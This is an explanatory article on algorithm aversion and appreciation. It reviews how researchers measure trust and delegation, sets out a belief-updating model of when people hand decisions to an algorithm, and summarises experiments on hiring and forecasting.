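# Human trust in algorithmic decisions: how accuracy affects who people want in control

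## Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and how they are measured

Suppose a company asks a job applicant whether a manager or a formula should decide on her application. The manager would read her file, talk to her and form an overall impression. The formula would multiply her test scores, interview rating and years of experience by fixed weights and add up the results. Employers, universities, lenders and courts all make selection decisions, which pick some people over others, and all of them can now give part of the work to an algorithm. An algorithm here means any fixed computational procedure that predicts or decides, from a weighted sum to a large language model. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have put versions of the applicant's choice to many thousands of people, and the results have been mixed. They differ partly because of how accurate people believe each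 decision-maker to be, and partly because of how researchers ask the question.

### Two effects that rest on different comparisons

Algorithm aversion means choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. Its apparent opposite, algorithm appreciation, means giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named it in *Algorithm appreciation*.

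One person can show both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, although the two sound contradictory. In many experiments on aversion, people choose between their own forecast and an algorithm's, while experiments on appreciation compare an algorithm with another person. Someone who thinks highly of her own judgment can rank herself above the algorithm and the algorithm above a stranger. When Logg and colleagues let people choose which of two estimates would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, while in a separate group only 66% chose it over their own. The algorithm was the same in both groups and only the human alternative differed, which is why Collins suggests in *Algorithm aversion* that part of the aversion may be a reluctance to take advice from anyone.

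The formula is an alternative to the manager's own judgment but not to the applicant's, so the manager has an extra reason to resist it, even if both have exactly the same opinion of it.

Writers also use "aversion" more loosely than the definition above. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, separate cases by how the algorithm performs compared with people. If the algorithm performs better, preferring the human looks like a serious mistake, though there may be a good reason to favour a human in the particular case. If nobody knows which is better, the preference may or may not be a mistake, and if people perform better, it is not a mistake. A headline about public aversion to algorithms could describe any of these situations.

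### The record that made the preference puzzling

A preference for managers needs explaining because experts have not generally predicted better than formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas in forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did as well as the experts or better. From 1979 on, Robyn Dawes added a large body of similar evidence, some of it about the success of graduate students. The experts who heard of Meehl's results were sceptical, and Logg and colleagues think his account of their reaction may be the first scholarly mention of distrust in algorithms.

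This literature calls the two methods clinical and mechanical. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as one that relies on informal contemplation and sometimes discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as one that relies on a formal procedure such as an equation. Both start from the same facts about a person, which can include an interviewer's rating. People may gather the information in either case, so the comparison is between ways of combining it.

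In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The best summary for hiring and admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues. It covers 25 samples from 17 studies, each of which tested a formula and expert judgment against the same later outcome. The figures below are average correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means the prediction carries no information and 1 means it is perfect.

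| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The formula's advantage in predicting job performance is large, even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations and often had more information about the candidates than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues attribute the experts' lower accuracy mainly to inconsistency. An expert will weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next, and these variations add noise but little insight. Earlier research had shown that a formula built to imitate an expert's past judgments predicts better than the expert does.

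There is little data on training, and the expert figure in the last row comes from only 161 students. Formulas tend to fit their original sample too well, and under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it did not reverse. The studies date from 1943 to 2003 and mostly concern regression equations and simple averages, so they don't show whether any particular hiring product on sale today works.

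The formula predicts job performance better than the experts do, but still not very well. Its correlation of .44 means that it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance, against about a twelfth for the experts. Anyone who watches such a formula at work will often see it make wrong predictions. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note in a review of personnel and educational selection that practitioners seldom use formulas.

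### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust, reliance and delegation are different, though everyday speech treats them as one thing. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice. Delegation means handing the decision to the algorithm, so that its choice takes effect.

People's trust in an algorithm does not always match how they use it. A loan officer may think poorly of a credit score but follow it because the bank requires her to. Another may think highly of the score because it usually agrees with him, without ever checking whether it was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue from cases like these that trust ratings cannot show whether people rely on a system well. In the research they review, relying well means accepting correct advice and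 rejecting incorrect advice. Overreliance is following the algorithm when it is wrong and one could have done better, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. By this standard, someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system will get good results but is not relying on it appropriately, because she never distinguished good recommendations from bad ones.

A person who delegates decisions to an algorithm accepts its errors along with its successes, without the chance to review each case. The choice therefore depends on which decision-maker errs less overall and on whatever else the person values about having a human there. The applicant faces this kind of choice. Dietvorst and colleagues also offered it when they asked participants to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten rounds.

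### Accuracy as people hear it, see it and believe it

Stated accuracy is how accurate experimenters tell participants an algorithm is, for example that it is right 90% of the time. Observed accuracy is how often the algorithm is right in the decisions whose outcomes participants see. Perceived accuracy is how accurate participants believe the algorithm is, and experimenters can't set it directly.

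Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect trust. They asked 1,994 people to predict, for forty speed dates, whether one partner would want to see the other again. Participants made each prediction, saw the model's and could then switch to it. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy and others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, but everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%. Stated accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it, though the effect shrank after this feedback. In a follow-up where the feedback showed the model had been right only 55% of the time, stated accuracy had at most a very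 small effect afterwards.

People also seem to compare the model's accuracy with their own. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that trust rose when the model's observed accuracy was higher than the participant's, except when it was well below the model's stated accuracy. People therefore need to know how accurate the alternative is, as well as the algorithm. The applicant who is told that the formula is right 70% of the time still has to guess how often the manager is right.

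Changing what people believe or understand about an algorithm does not always change how they use it. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that the confidence attached to a model's predictions significantly changed how accurate people believed the model to be, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy figure. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system any better.

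Suppose an applicant hears that the formula is right more often than the manager and still picks the manager. She may doubt the figure, or think it does not apply to someone with her unusual history. In that case she cares about accuracy but disagrees with the experimenter about the facts, and better evidence might change her mind. Or she may fully believe the figure and still want a human. Only the second reason shows a wish for human involvement that better performance cannot remove, and researchers cannot distinguish the two reasons if they record only the stated figure and her choice.

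Some of the causes of aversion that Sunstein and Gaffe list are beliefs about accuracy. One is the belief that human experts have knowledge no algorithm could use, and not knowing why algorithms perform well is in effect another. A desire for agency and a moral or emotional dislike of judgment by machine are separate from accuracy. The remaining cause, that people react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a human's, is harder to classify. People may infer too much about an algorithm's accuracy from its mistakes, or they may mind those mistakes more than a human's.

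### Choices, ratings and weight of advice

The simplest measure is a choice between decision-makers. It comes closest to the decision at issue, and people have reason to answer carefully when money depends on their choice. But it doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option, and the result depends on which options are offered. For example, an applicant who would like the manager to decide after seeing the formula's score cannot say so if the only options are the manager and the formula.

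In a rating task, people score their trust in the human and in the algorithm separately, and the gap is the difference between the two scores. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases* uses this method with language models as the subjects.

The 2026 paper put the questions to eight language models instead of people, and counted a higher score for the human as aversion and for the algorithm as appreciation. It took this definition from an earlier study by Castelo and colleagues, whose human participants were averse in 77% of tasks. All eight models gave the human the higher score, but the size of the gap depended on the algorithm's label. Compared with a plain "algorithm", the models trusted an "expert algorithm" more and an "LLM agent" less. The ratings have no consequences for whoever gives them, and a gap of ten points does not show how anyone would act.

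Weight of advice measures how far people move. A participant makes a first estimate, receives advice and makes a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a manager expects an applicant to score 60 out of 100 in her first performance review. After receiving advice that the score will be 80, the manager revises the estimate to 65. The weight of advice is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25, so the manager has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it would give 1. To test for algorithm appreciation, researchers give two groups the same advice, tell one group that it comes from an algorithm and the other that it comes from people, and compare the average weights. Because both groups receive the same number, the quality of the advice cannot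 explain a difference in the weights.

Researchers can also use this measure to compare the weight people give advice with the weight they should give it. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen peer, averaging the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, is generally most accurate, but people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. Logg and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment where the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice pooled the estimates of 314 people. Participants showed algorithm appreciation by giving the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 against 0.24. But the most accurate weight for the pooled advice was close to 1, so they also under-relied on the algorithm, and by more than they under-relied on the person.

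Weight of advice is undefined when a participant's first estimate equals the advice. It also requires a numerical answer, so it cannot be used for decisions such as whether to hire someone. For yes-or-no predictions, researchers can instead count how often people switch to the algorithm's answer, as Yin and colleagues did. Weight of advice also cannot compare an algorithm with the participant's own judgment, because participants do not receive their own judgment as advice.

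Different measures of algorithm aversion and appreciation often give conflicting results. When people choose between sources or rate them, they tend to prefer algorithms for objective, quantitative tasks, humans for subjective ones, and a combination of the two over either alone. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports that this pattern often vanishes or even reverses when people revise an estimate after receiving unsolicited advice. In that article's own two experiments, on geopolitical forecasts, participants tended to choose the combined source when they could, but they revised their forecasts similarly whichever source they had chosen. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports much the same from earlier studies, in which people changed their forecasts about half the time whatever the source,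 but stated a clear preference when asked.

Some contradictions between studies may come from differences in method. Harvey and De Baets (2025) raise this possibility in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* for studies of feedback, where experiments that asked for a choice had reached the opposite conclusion from those that measured advice-taking. Choices are the most direct evidence of who people think should decide, while weight of advice is better evidence of how a manager would use an algorithm's score.

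### The decider, the person decided about and the onlooker

Early research studied people who make the decision, like the manager in the opening example. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021) reviews the growing work on everyone else, and distinguishes the people a decision targets, like the applicant, from those who only observe its effects.

Accuracy matters differently to the manager, the applicant and the onlooker. A manager gains from good hires, but may also worry about being blamed for a bad one or losing standing if a formula does her job. An applicant wants the position, so an accurate decision-maker helps her if she is a strong candidate. A weak candidate's best hope is a decision-maker who makes mistakes, and she might sensibly choose the less accurate of the two. An applicant may also want to explain a gap in her record, which a formula with fixed inputs does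 not let her do. An onlooker, such as a customer of the company or a voter thinking about parole, has no stake in any single case and can care about how the system treats people overall.

Experiments assign participants these roles, sometimes implicitly. A student who bets a bonus on her own forecasts is a decider, while a survey respondent who reads about a rejected borrower is an onlooker unless asked to imagine being the borrower. The 2021 review found that people react differently to automated decisions when a human keeps some control over the outcome, and warned that relying heavily on such imagined scenarios may limit how far the findings generalise.

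## When it makes sense to hand over a decision: a model of beliefs about accuracy

The applicant who picks the manager over the formula may be making a mistake or may be perfectly reasonable, depending on what she believes and what she wants. Suppose she cares about two things: whether the decision is right, and whether a human makes it. Let $a$ be the share of cases she thinks the formula gets right, and $h$ the share she thinks the manager gets right. Let $c$ be her control premium, the accuracy she is willing to give up to keep a human in control. Then she should delegate to the formula when

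$$a > h + c$$

If she thinks the formula is right 60% of the time and the manager 70%, she should choose the manager even if her control premium is zero.

If the formula improves until it is right 90% of the time, she may still choose the manager for any of four reasons. She may have started with a very low estimate of the formula's accuracy, or raised that estimate too slowly as the results improved. She may overrate the manager. Or she may have a large control premium, which is the only one of the four that is not a belief about accuracy.

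Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, whom Sunstein and Gaffe quote, used the term "control premium" in 2017 for what people will give up to make their own choices. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest several motives for it. Some people enjoy choosing, for example when planning a holiday, while others want to be responsible for the outcome, even a bad one, or want to learn by practice. The premium can also be negative, because some people find decisions stressful and would rather not make them. These motives fit the manager but not the applicant, who doesn't make the decision either way. Her premium must come from something else, such as a moral conviction that only humans should make judgments about people.

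The premium should also depend on the stakes. Suppose a right decision is worth $V$ to someone, and having a human decide is worth $k$ whatever the outcome. Delegating is then worth $aV$ and keeping the human is worth $hV + k$, so the control premium $c$ equals $k/V$. If $k$ is fixed, the premium shrinks as the decision becomes more important. But Sunstein and Gaffe think moral discomfort with algorithms may be stronger in grave decisions, such as bail or asylum. In that case $k$ rises with $V$, and the premium may not shrink. The survey experiments discussed later measure its size by how much accuracy people would trade for human control.

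### Learning from ten decisions at a time

Suppose the applicant initially believes that the formula is right 60% of the time and the manager 70%, and has no control premium. The company then shows her ten of the formula's past decisions, nine of which were right.

The standard way to calculate how far her belief should move is Beta-Binomial updating, which treats a starting belief as a record of imaginary cases. Say that her 60% is worth 6 successes in 10. She adds the 9 real successes to the 6 imaginary ones, and the 10 real cases to the 10 imaginary ones. That makes 15 successes in 20 cases, or 75%. In general, if a starting belief $p$ is worth $S$ cases and she then sees $s$ successes and $f$ failures,

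$$\text{new belief} = \frac{S p + s}{S + s + f}$$

The name comes from two probability distributions. A Beta distribution describes her uncertainty about the formula's true accuracy, and a binomial distribution describes how many successes a given accuracy would produce in ten tries.

Her belief stays well below 90% because ten cases are weak evidence. A formula that is right only 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten cases right.

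A Bayesian, someone who follows this calculation exactly, now believes the formula is right 75% of the time and delegates. A slower learner with the same goal, starting belief and evidence moves only half as far, from 60% to 67.5%, and keeps the manager.

The formula then gets another 9 out of 10 right. The Bayesian has now counted 24 successes in 30 cases and moves to 80%. The slower learner's new belief depends on how she halves the update. If she applies the calculation to her own current belief after each run and then goes half of the way, her 67.5% counts as 13.5 successes in 20 cases. Adding the new run gives 22.5 successes in 30, or 75%. Half of the way from 67.5% to 75% is 71.25%, so she delegates after the second run. If she instead moves half as far as the Bayesian does after each run, she adds half of 5 points and reaches exactly 70%. That only ties with the manager, so she would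 switch after the third run.

The table uses the version in which she starts from her own belief. It shows how many runs, each with 9 of 10 decisions right, each learner needs before delegating.

| Assumptions | Bayesian | Half-speed learner |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 2 |
| Starting belief of 40%, worth 10 cases | 2 | 7 |
| Starting belief of 60%, worth 100 cases | 6 | 13 |
| Belief that the manager is right 80% of the time | 3 | 11 |
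| Control premium of 5 points | 2 | 4 |
| Control premium of 20 points | never | never |

Overrating the manager delays delegation more when learning is slow. Overrating by ten points adds two runs for the Bayesian and nine for the slower learner. A control premium of ten points would have the same effect. With a premium of 20 points, neither learner ever delegates, because the formula would have to be right more than 90% of the time and it is not that accurate.

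Someone can also learn slowly without making any error. If the applicant has good grounds for a firm belief, such as long experience with similar formulas, ten new cases should barely change it. This is why the Bayesian whose starting belief is worth 100 cases needs six runs.

### Half-speed learning in an experiment

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured most of these quantities in real people. They recruited 240 US adults online, who made 30 decisions each, or 7,200 in total. Each participant did three tasks with a simulated AI assistant, in a randomly assigned order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a one-day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

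Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in themselves and how likely the assistant was to be right. They also said what they would believe about the assistant after one correct answer and after one wrong one. The less a participant's belief would change, the more past cases her starting belief is worth. Someone at 60% who would move to 64% after one success is treating her belief as if it came from about ten cases with six successes, because one more success makes 7 in 11, or 64%. Someone who would move from 60% to 80% is giving her starting belief the weight of one case.

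For each of the ten decisions in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and reported their beliefs again. They earned a fixed £2.25, plus up to £3 for good performance.

On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as the Bayesian calculation implied. This estimate excludes participants whose answers about hypothetical successes and failures were incoherent. With looser inclusion rules, it was 0.47 to 0.49. The calculation was based on what participants had earlier said they would believe, so firm starting beliefs cannot easily explain the shortfall.

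*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the belief reports behind this average did not change at all after feedback. Among the reports that did change, the updating rate was 0.95, close to the full Bayesian amount. That rate is high partly because it leaves out the reports that didn't change, so it doesn't show that anyone learns like a Bayesian. An unchanged report also doesn't prove that the participant learned nothing, since they may have rounded or not bothered to move the slider for a small change. But participants whose reports never changed had seen feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and they ended with less accurate beliefs.

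The average updating rate isn't enough to predict how many people will hand over the decision. In the worked example, if every applicant moves her belief half as far as she should after the first run, all of them are at 67.5% and nobody delegates. If half of them don't move and the other half move all the way, the average is still 67.5%, but the half at 75% delegate.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task ten points more optimistic about the assistant started the next about three to four points more optimistic. Some of this may only reflect that some people are more optimistic about AI in every task. The link almost disappeared when Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, but this is a weak test because each person made only two transitions. The random task order gives cleaner evidence of a small carryover effect. Ten more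 points of actual accuracy in one task raised the starting belief in the next by about 0.9 points, so people who came from the picture task started roughly five points higher than people who came from grammar.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over from one task to another as irrational, which seems too strict. If the same assistant does both tasks, its record on one is some evidence about the other, especially for a person who knows nothing else about it. Carry-over becomes a problem when the old impression outweighs direct evidence from the new task. Each additional point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation was also associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher.

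Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether they delegated. The article's introduction states that self-confidence did not predict delegation after accounting for beliefs about the assistant, but its abstract states that self-confidence independently reduced reliance. The regression results support the abstract. With both predictors in the same analysis, rating the assistant's accuracy ten points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and self-confidence ten points higher was associated with about 14% lower odds.

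This is roughly what the delegation rule predicts. The human alternative here was the participant, so self-confidence stands in for $h$, and the rule implies that $a$ and $h$ should have equal and opposite effects. The two estimates are close enough to be consistent with that. But participants reported these beliefs rather than being assigned them, so something else about confident people could explain part of the result. Each level of accuracy was also used in only one task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a 30% success rate from the effect of the grammar task.

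### Small errors, large errors and the hope of a perfect forecast

The delegation rule counts every decision as right or wrong. But a numerical forecast can also be nearly right, and people may care about this in a way average error doesn't capture. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 would therefore feel much larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12.

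Suppose the manager and the formula both forecast an employee's score in a performance review. The formula is always off by exactly 1 point. The manager is exactly right half of the time and off by 2 points the other half. Both have an average error of 1 point. Now suppose that an error of $e$ points causes dissatisfaction of $\sqrt{e}$, so that the first point of error costs 1 and the next only 0.41. The average dissatisfaction is

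$$\text{formula: } \sqrt{1} = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{manager: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$$

Someone with these feelings prefers the manager. She would still prefer the manager if the bad forecasts were off by 3 points, even though the manager's average error would be 1.5 points against the formula's 1. She becomes indifferent only when the bad forecasts are off by 4 points, which makes the manager's average error twice the formula's. She can prefer the manager without disliking algorithms, because she is gambling on a perfect forecast.

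Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, ran almost exactly this comparison with 501 people. Participants saw three numbers, predicted a fourth and then learned the right answer and a statistical model's prediction. After 20 rounds they chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 minus 10 cents for each unit of error. For half of them the model was always off by one, and for the others it was equally likely to be exactly right or off by two. The average bonus from using either model was 90 cents. Of the participants whose model was always off by one, 36% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those whose model's error varied.

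That 15-point gap is good evidence for the account, because the groups differed only in the spread of the model's errors. But it leaves a lot unexplained. Participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 beat the model in the practice rounds, yet almost half turned down even the more variable model. They may have overrated themselves or wanted to keep control, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

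People will also give up some money for a better chance of being exactly right. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, participants chose between two models under a bonus scheme that heavily penalized large errors. One model was exactly right in six of nine cases and badly wrong in the other three. The other was never exactly right but avoided the largest errors, and would have earned about six cents more on average. Even so, 87% chose the first. But when a model was perfect in two cases out of ten and off by four or eight in the rest, 92% preferred one that was always off by one, although the expected pay was equal. Most people evidently care about the size of an error as well as whether there is one.

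Diminishing sensitivity puts algorithms at a disadvantage in unpredictable settings, where even the best possible algorithm is less often nearly perfect. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm in more unpredictable domains, and that they chose between methods by how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. According to *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, people turned to their own forecasts even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own had a better chance of being perfect.

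Because job performance is hard to predict, this account may help explain why managers resist formulas that forecast it. The account is less useful for explaining a single yes-or-no decision. If an applicant is either suitable or not, all errors are the same size, and the decision-maker who is right more often is also more likely to be perfect.

A representative survey reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* found no sign of diminishing sensitivity, and no link between people's willingness to take risks and the errors they would accept from algorithms. But the survey asked how many errors people would accept, not how far off a single forecast could be, so its results can be consistent with diminishing sensitivity to the size of a forecast's error.

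### Mistakes and preferences

Overrating the human is a mistake because it is a false belief about how often someone is right. Overconfident managers in the hiring experiments below make this mistake about themselves. A low starting belief is a mistake only if it ignores evidence the person already had, so someone unfamiliar with hiring formulas who guesses 40% is not making one. Slow learning is a mistake when people revise their beliefs less than their own stated beliefs imply they should. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues did this on average, if their reports reflect what they really thought.

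Dietvorst has described another mistake, in which people compare the algorithm with a target instead of with the human. An article from Chicago Booth reports that when participants learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, they kept to human forecasts even if they believed the algorithm would do better. In the delegation rule, they had replaced $h$ with the score they hoped for, although the human would usually have missed that target too, and by more.

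The control premium is a preference, not a factual error, so it would be odd to tell a traveller that she is wrong to enjoy planning her own trip. However, it matters who bears the consequences. A manager who keeps control of hiring because it is satisfying may harm the employer and good applicants whom the formula would have hired.

Diminishing sensitivity to error is harder to classify as a preference or a mistake. Dietvorst treats it as a preference, and some of the evidence supports this. When participants saw a range of past outcomes and had to predict the next one, most named one of the most common outcomes, which gives the best chance of being exactly right. Those who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to do this, the opposite of what we would expect if they were confused. But Dietvorst also suggests that people may remember forecasts only roughly, as right, close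 or way off. If poor memory makes a large error seem no worse than a moderate one, the resulting choice looks more like a mistake.

The number of forecasts also matters. A person who wants one forecast, for a single match or journey, can reasonably prefer a good chance of an exact answer. A company that forecasts demand every quarter pays for all of its errors, including the large ones, and if its costs rise in proportion to the error, it should care about the average error. Dietvorst's participants chose a method for a single prediction, and he leaves open whether they would choose differently when setting a policy for many predictions.

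## Experiments in which people watch an algorithm perform

An employer that uses a hiring formula will eventually see it fail, because some of the people it rates highly will do badly in the job. In the experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name, Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond to seeing such failures. They found that people were fairly willing to bet on a statistical model until they had watched it perform. Other writers often cite the experiments as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, which is a broader claim than the one Dietvorst and colleagues' results support.

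### Betting on a model before and after seeing it

The 2015 article reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years later. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population rank and the number of major airports. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

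Four of the five studies randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group made practice forecasts and learned the right answers, another watched the model's forecasts alongside the right answers, a third did both, and the last did neither. The student studies had 15 practice rounds and the state studies had 10. Everyone then chose whether the human's or the model's forecasts would determine their bonus. In the first student study, the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The state studies had a single paid forecast, worth $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

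The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasters' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and almost twice as large in forecasts about states. The table gives the results of the largest study, in which 1,036 people ranked states. The counts behind the choice shares come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data that matched the published results. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

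| What participants saw before betting | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Watching the model reduced the share who bet on it from 57% to 43%, while practising had no clear effect. About nine in ten of those who saw both the model's performance and their own had seen the model do better, and the effect remained when Dietvorst and colleagues counted only these people. In a smaller version of the study, with 410 participants, the effect was not statistically significant among such people. The model's forecasts would have earned participants 49 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for their own.

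Another of the studies replaced the participant's own forecasts with those of a past participant. Watching the model still made people less likely to bet on it, so the effect can't come only from people's attachment to their own judgment.

The 14-point effect in the large state study was smaller than the one in the first student study. *Replication report resources*, a guide for researchers who plan to repeat the experiment, lists one published replication of the large study. Jung and Seiter ran it in 2021 and found an effect of similar size. That is reassuring, but one replication is not many for a result that so much later research builds on.

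### Why people left the better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues think that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver will probably dismiss the mistake, but may stop using a navigation app that suggested the same detour. The confidence ratings are consistent with this view. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one, although the human made larger errors.

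However, participants gave these ratings after placing their bets, so some may have adjusted them to justify the choice. Expectations of the model also started higher, so they had more room to fall. In the large state study, people with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. People who had watched only the model expected it to get 15 right, and people who had only practised expected to get 8 right themselves. Both estimates were still far too high, but each was about half the estimate from people with no experience, so people seem to have judged the model and themselves about equally harshly.

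Participants were less even-handed about average error, overestimating the model's but not their own. Those who saw both forecasters thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average, when it had missed by 4.4 in the rounds they watched. They put their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right.

Even so, these participants believed on average that the model was more accurate than they were, yet 58% bet on themselves. Under the delegation rule in the previous section, someone with those beliefs and no control premium should choose the model. Across the five studies, most people who had equal confidence in the two forecasters chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform. Among people with the same relative confidence, those who had watched the model were also less likely to bet on it. Participants' reported beliefs therefore do not explain part of the effect.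 That part may be a dislike of relying on something one has seen fail, or a five-point scale may be too crude to record how far confidence fell.

The hope of a perfect forecast, which Dietvorst later made central to his account of algorithm aversion, does not explain these results well. In every group of the large state study, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among participants who expected the model to be perfect more often than themselves, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

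People's confidence in themselves also affected whether they chose the model. In a study where all 206 participants saw both forecasters, some were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of a student's result, while others were paid for forecasts within 5 percentiles or according to their average error. Participants with the easier 20-percentile target were less likely to choose the model. They rated the model about the same as the others did but were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

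### Advice from an algorithm with no record

Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never saw how well the algorithm had done. The table shows how much weight they gave the same advice, depending on whether they were told it came from an algorithm or from people.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from an algorithm | Weight of advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
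| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight, with human advice from one person | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the first three experiments, participants were told that the human advice was an average or pooled estimate from many people, so they were not just discounting one stranger's guess. In the fourth, the human adviser was a single participant, and it is sensible to give one person's advice less weight. Another 52 people in that experiment could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm.

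These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a society for the study of judgment and decision-making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it less.

As described earlier, 403 people who had not seen any forecasts in the state-ranking task were less likely to choose the algorithm over themselves than over another participant. Their confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both cases, at 3.72 out of 5 when the alternative was themselves and 3.80 when it was another participant. But they rated themselves higher (2.86) than another participant (2.53).

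Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of them working for the US government, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Both groups guessed a weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formially begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, the public made more accurate final forecasts than the professionals. That result rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong. The finding about how much weight each group gave to advice is firmer, but it is evidence that experts discount advice in general, not algorithms in particular.

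The two articles agree more than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had seen no record of performance either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Only Dietvorst and colleagues also showed participants a record, and the preference weakened once they did. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms and then find that the algorithm is imperfect. Someone who has never seen a hiring formula work could show algorithm appreciation at first and algorithm aversion after watching it for a week.

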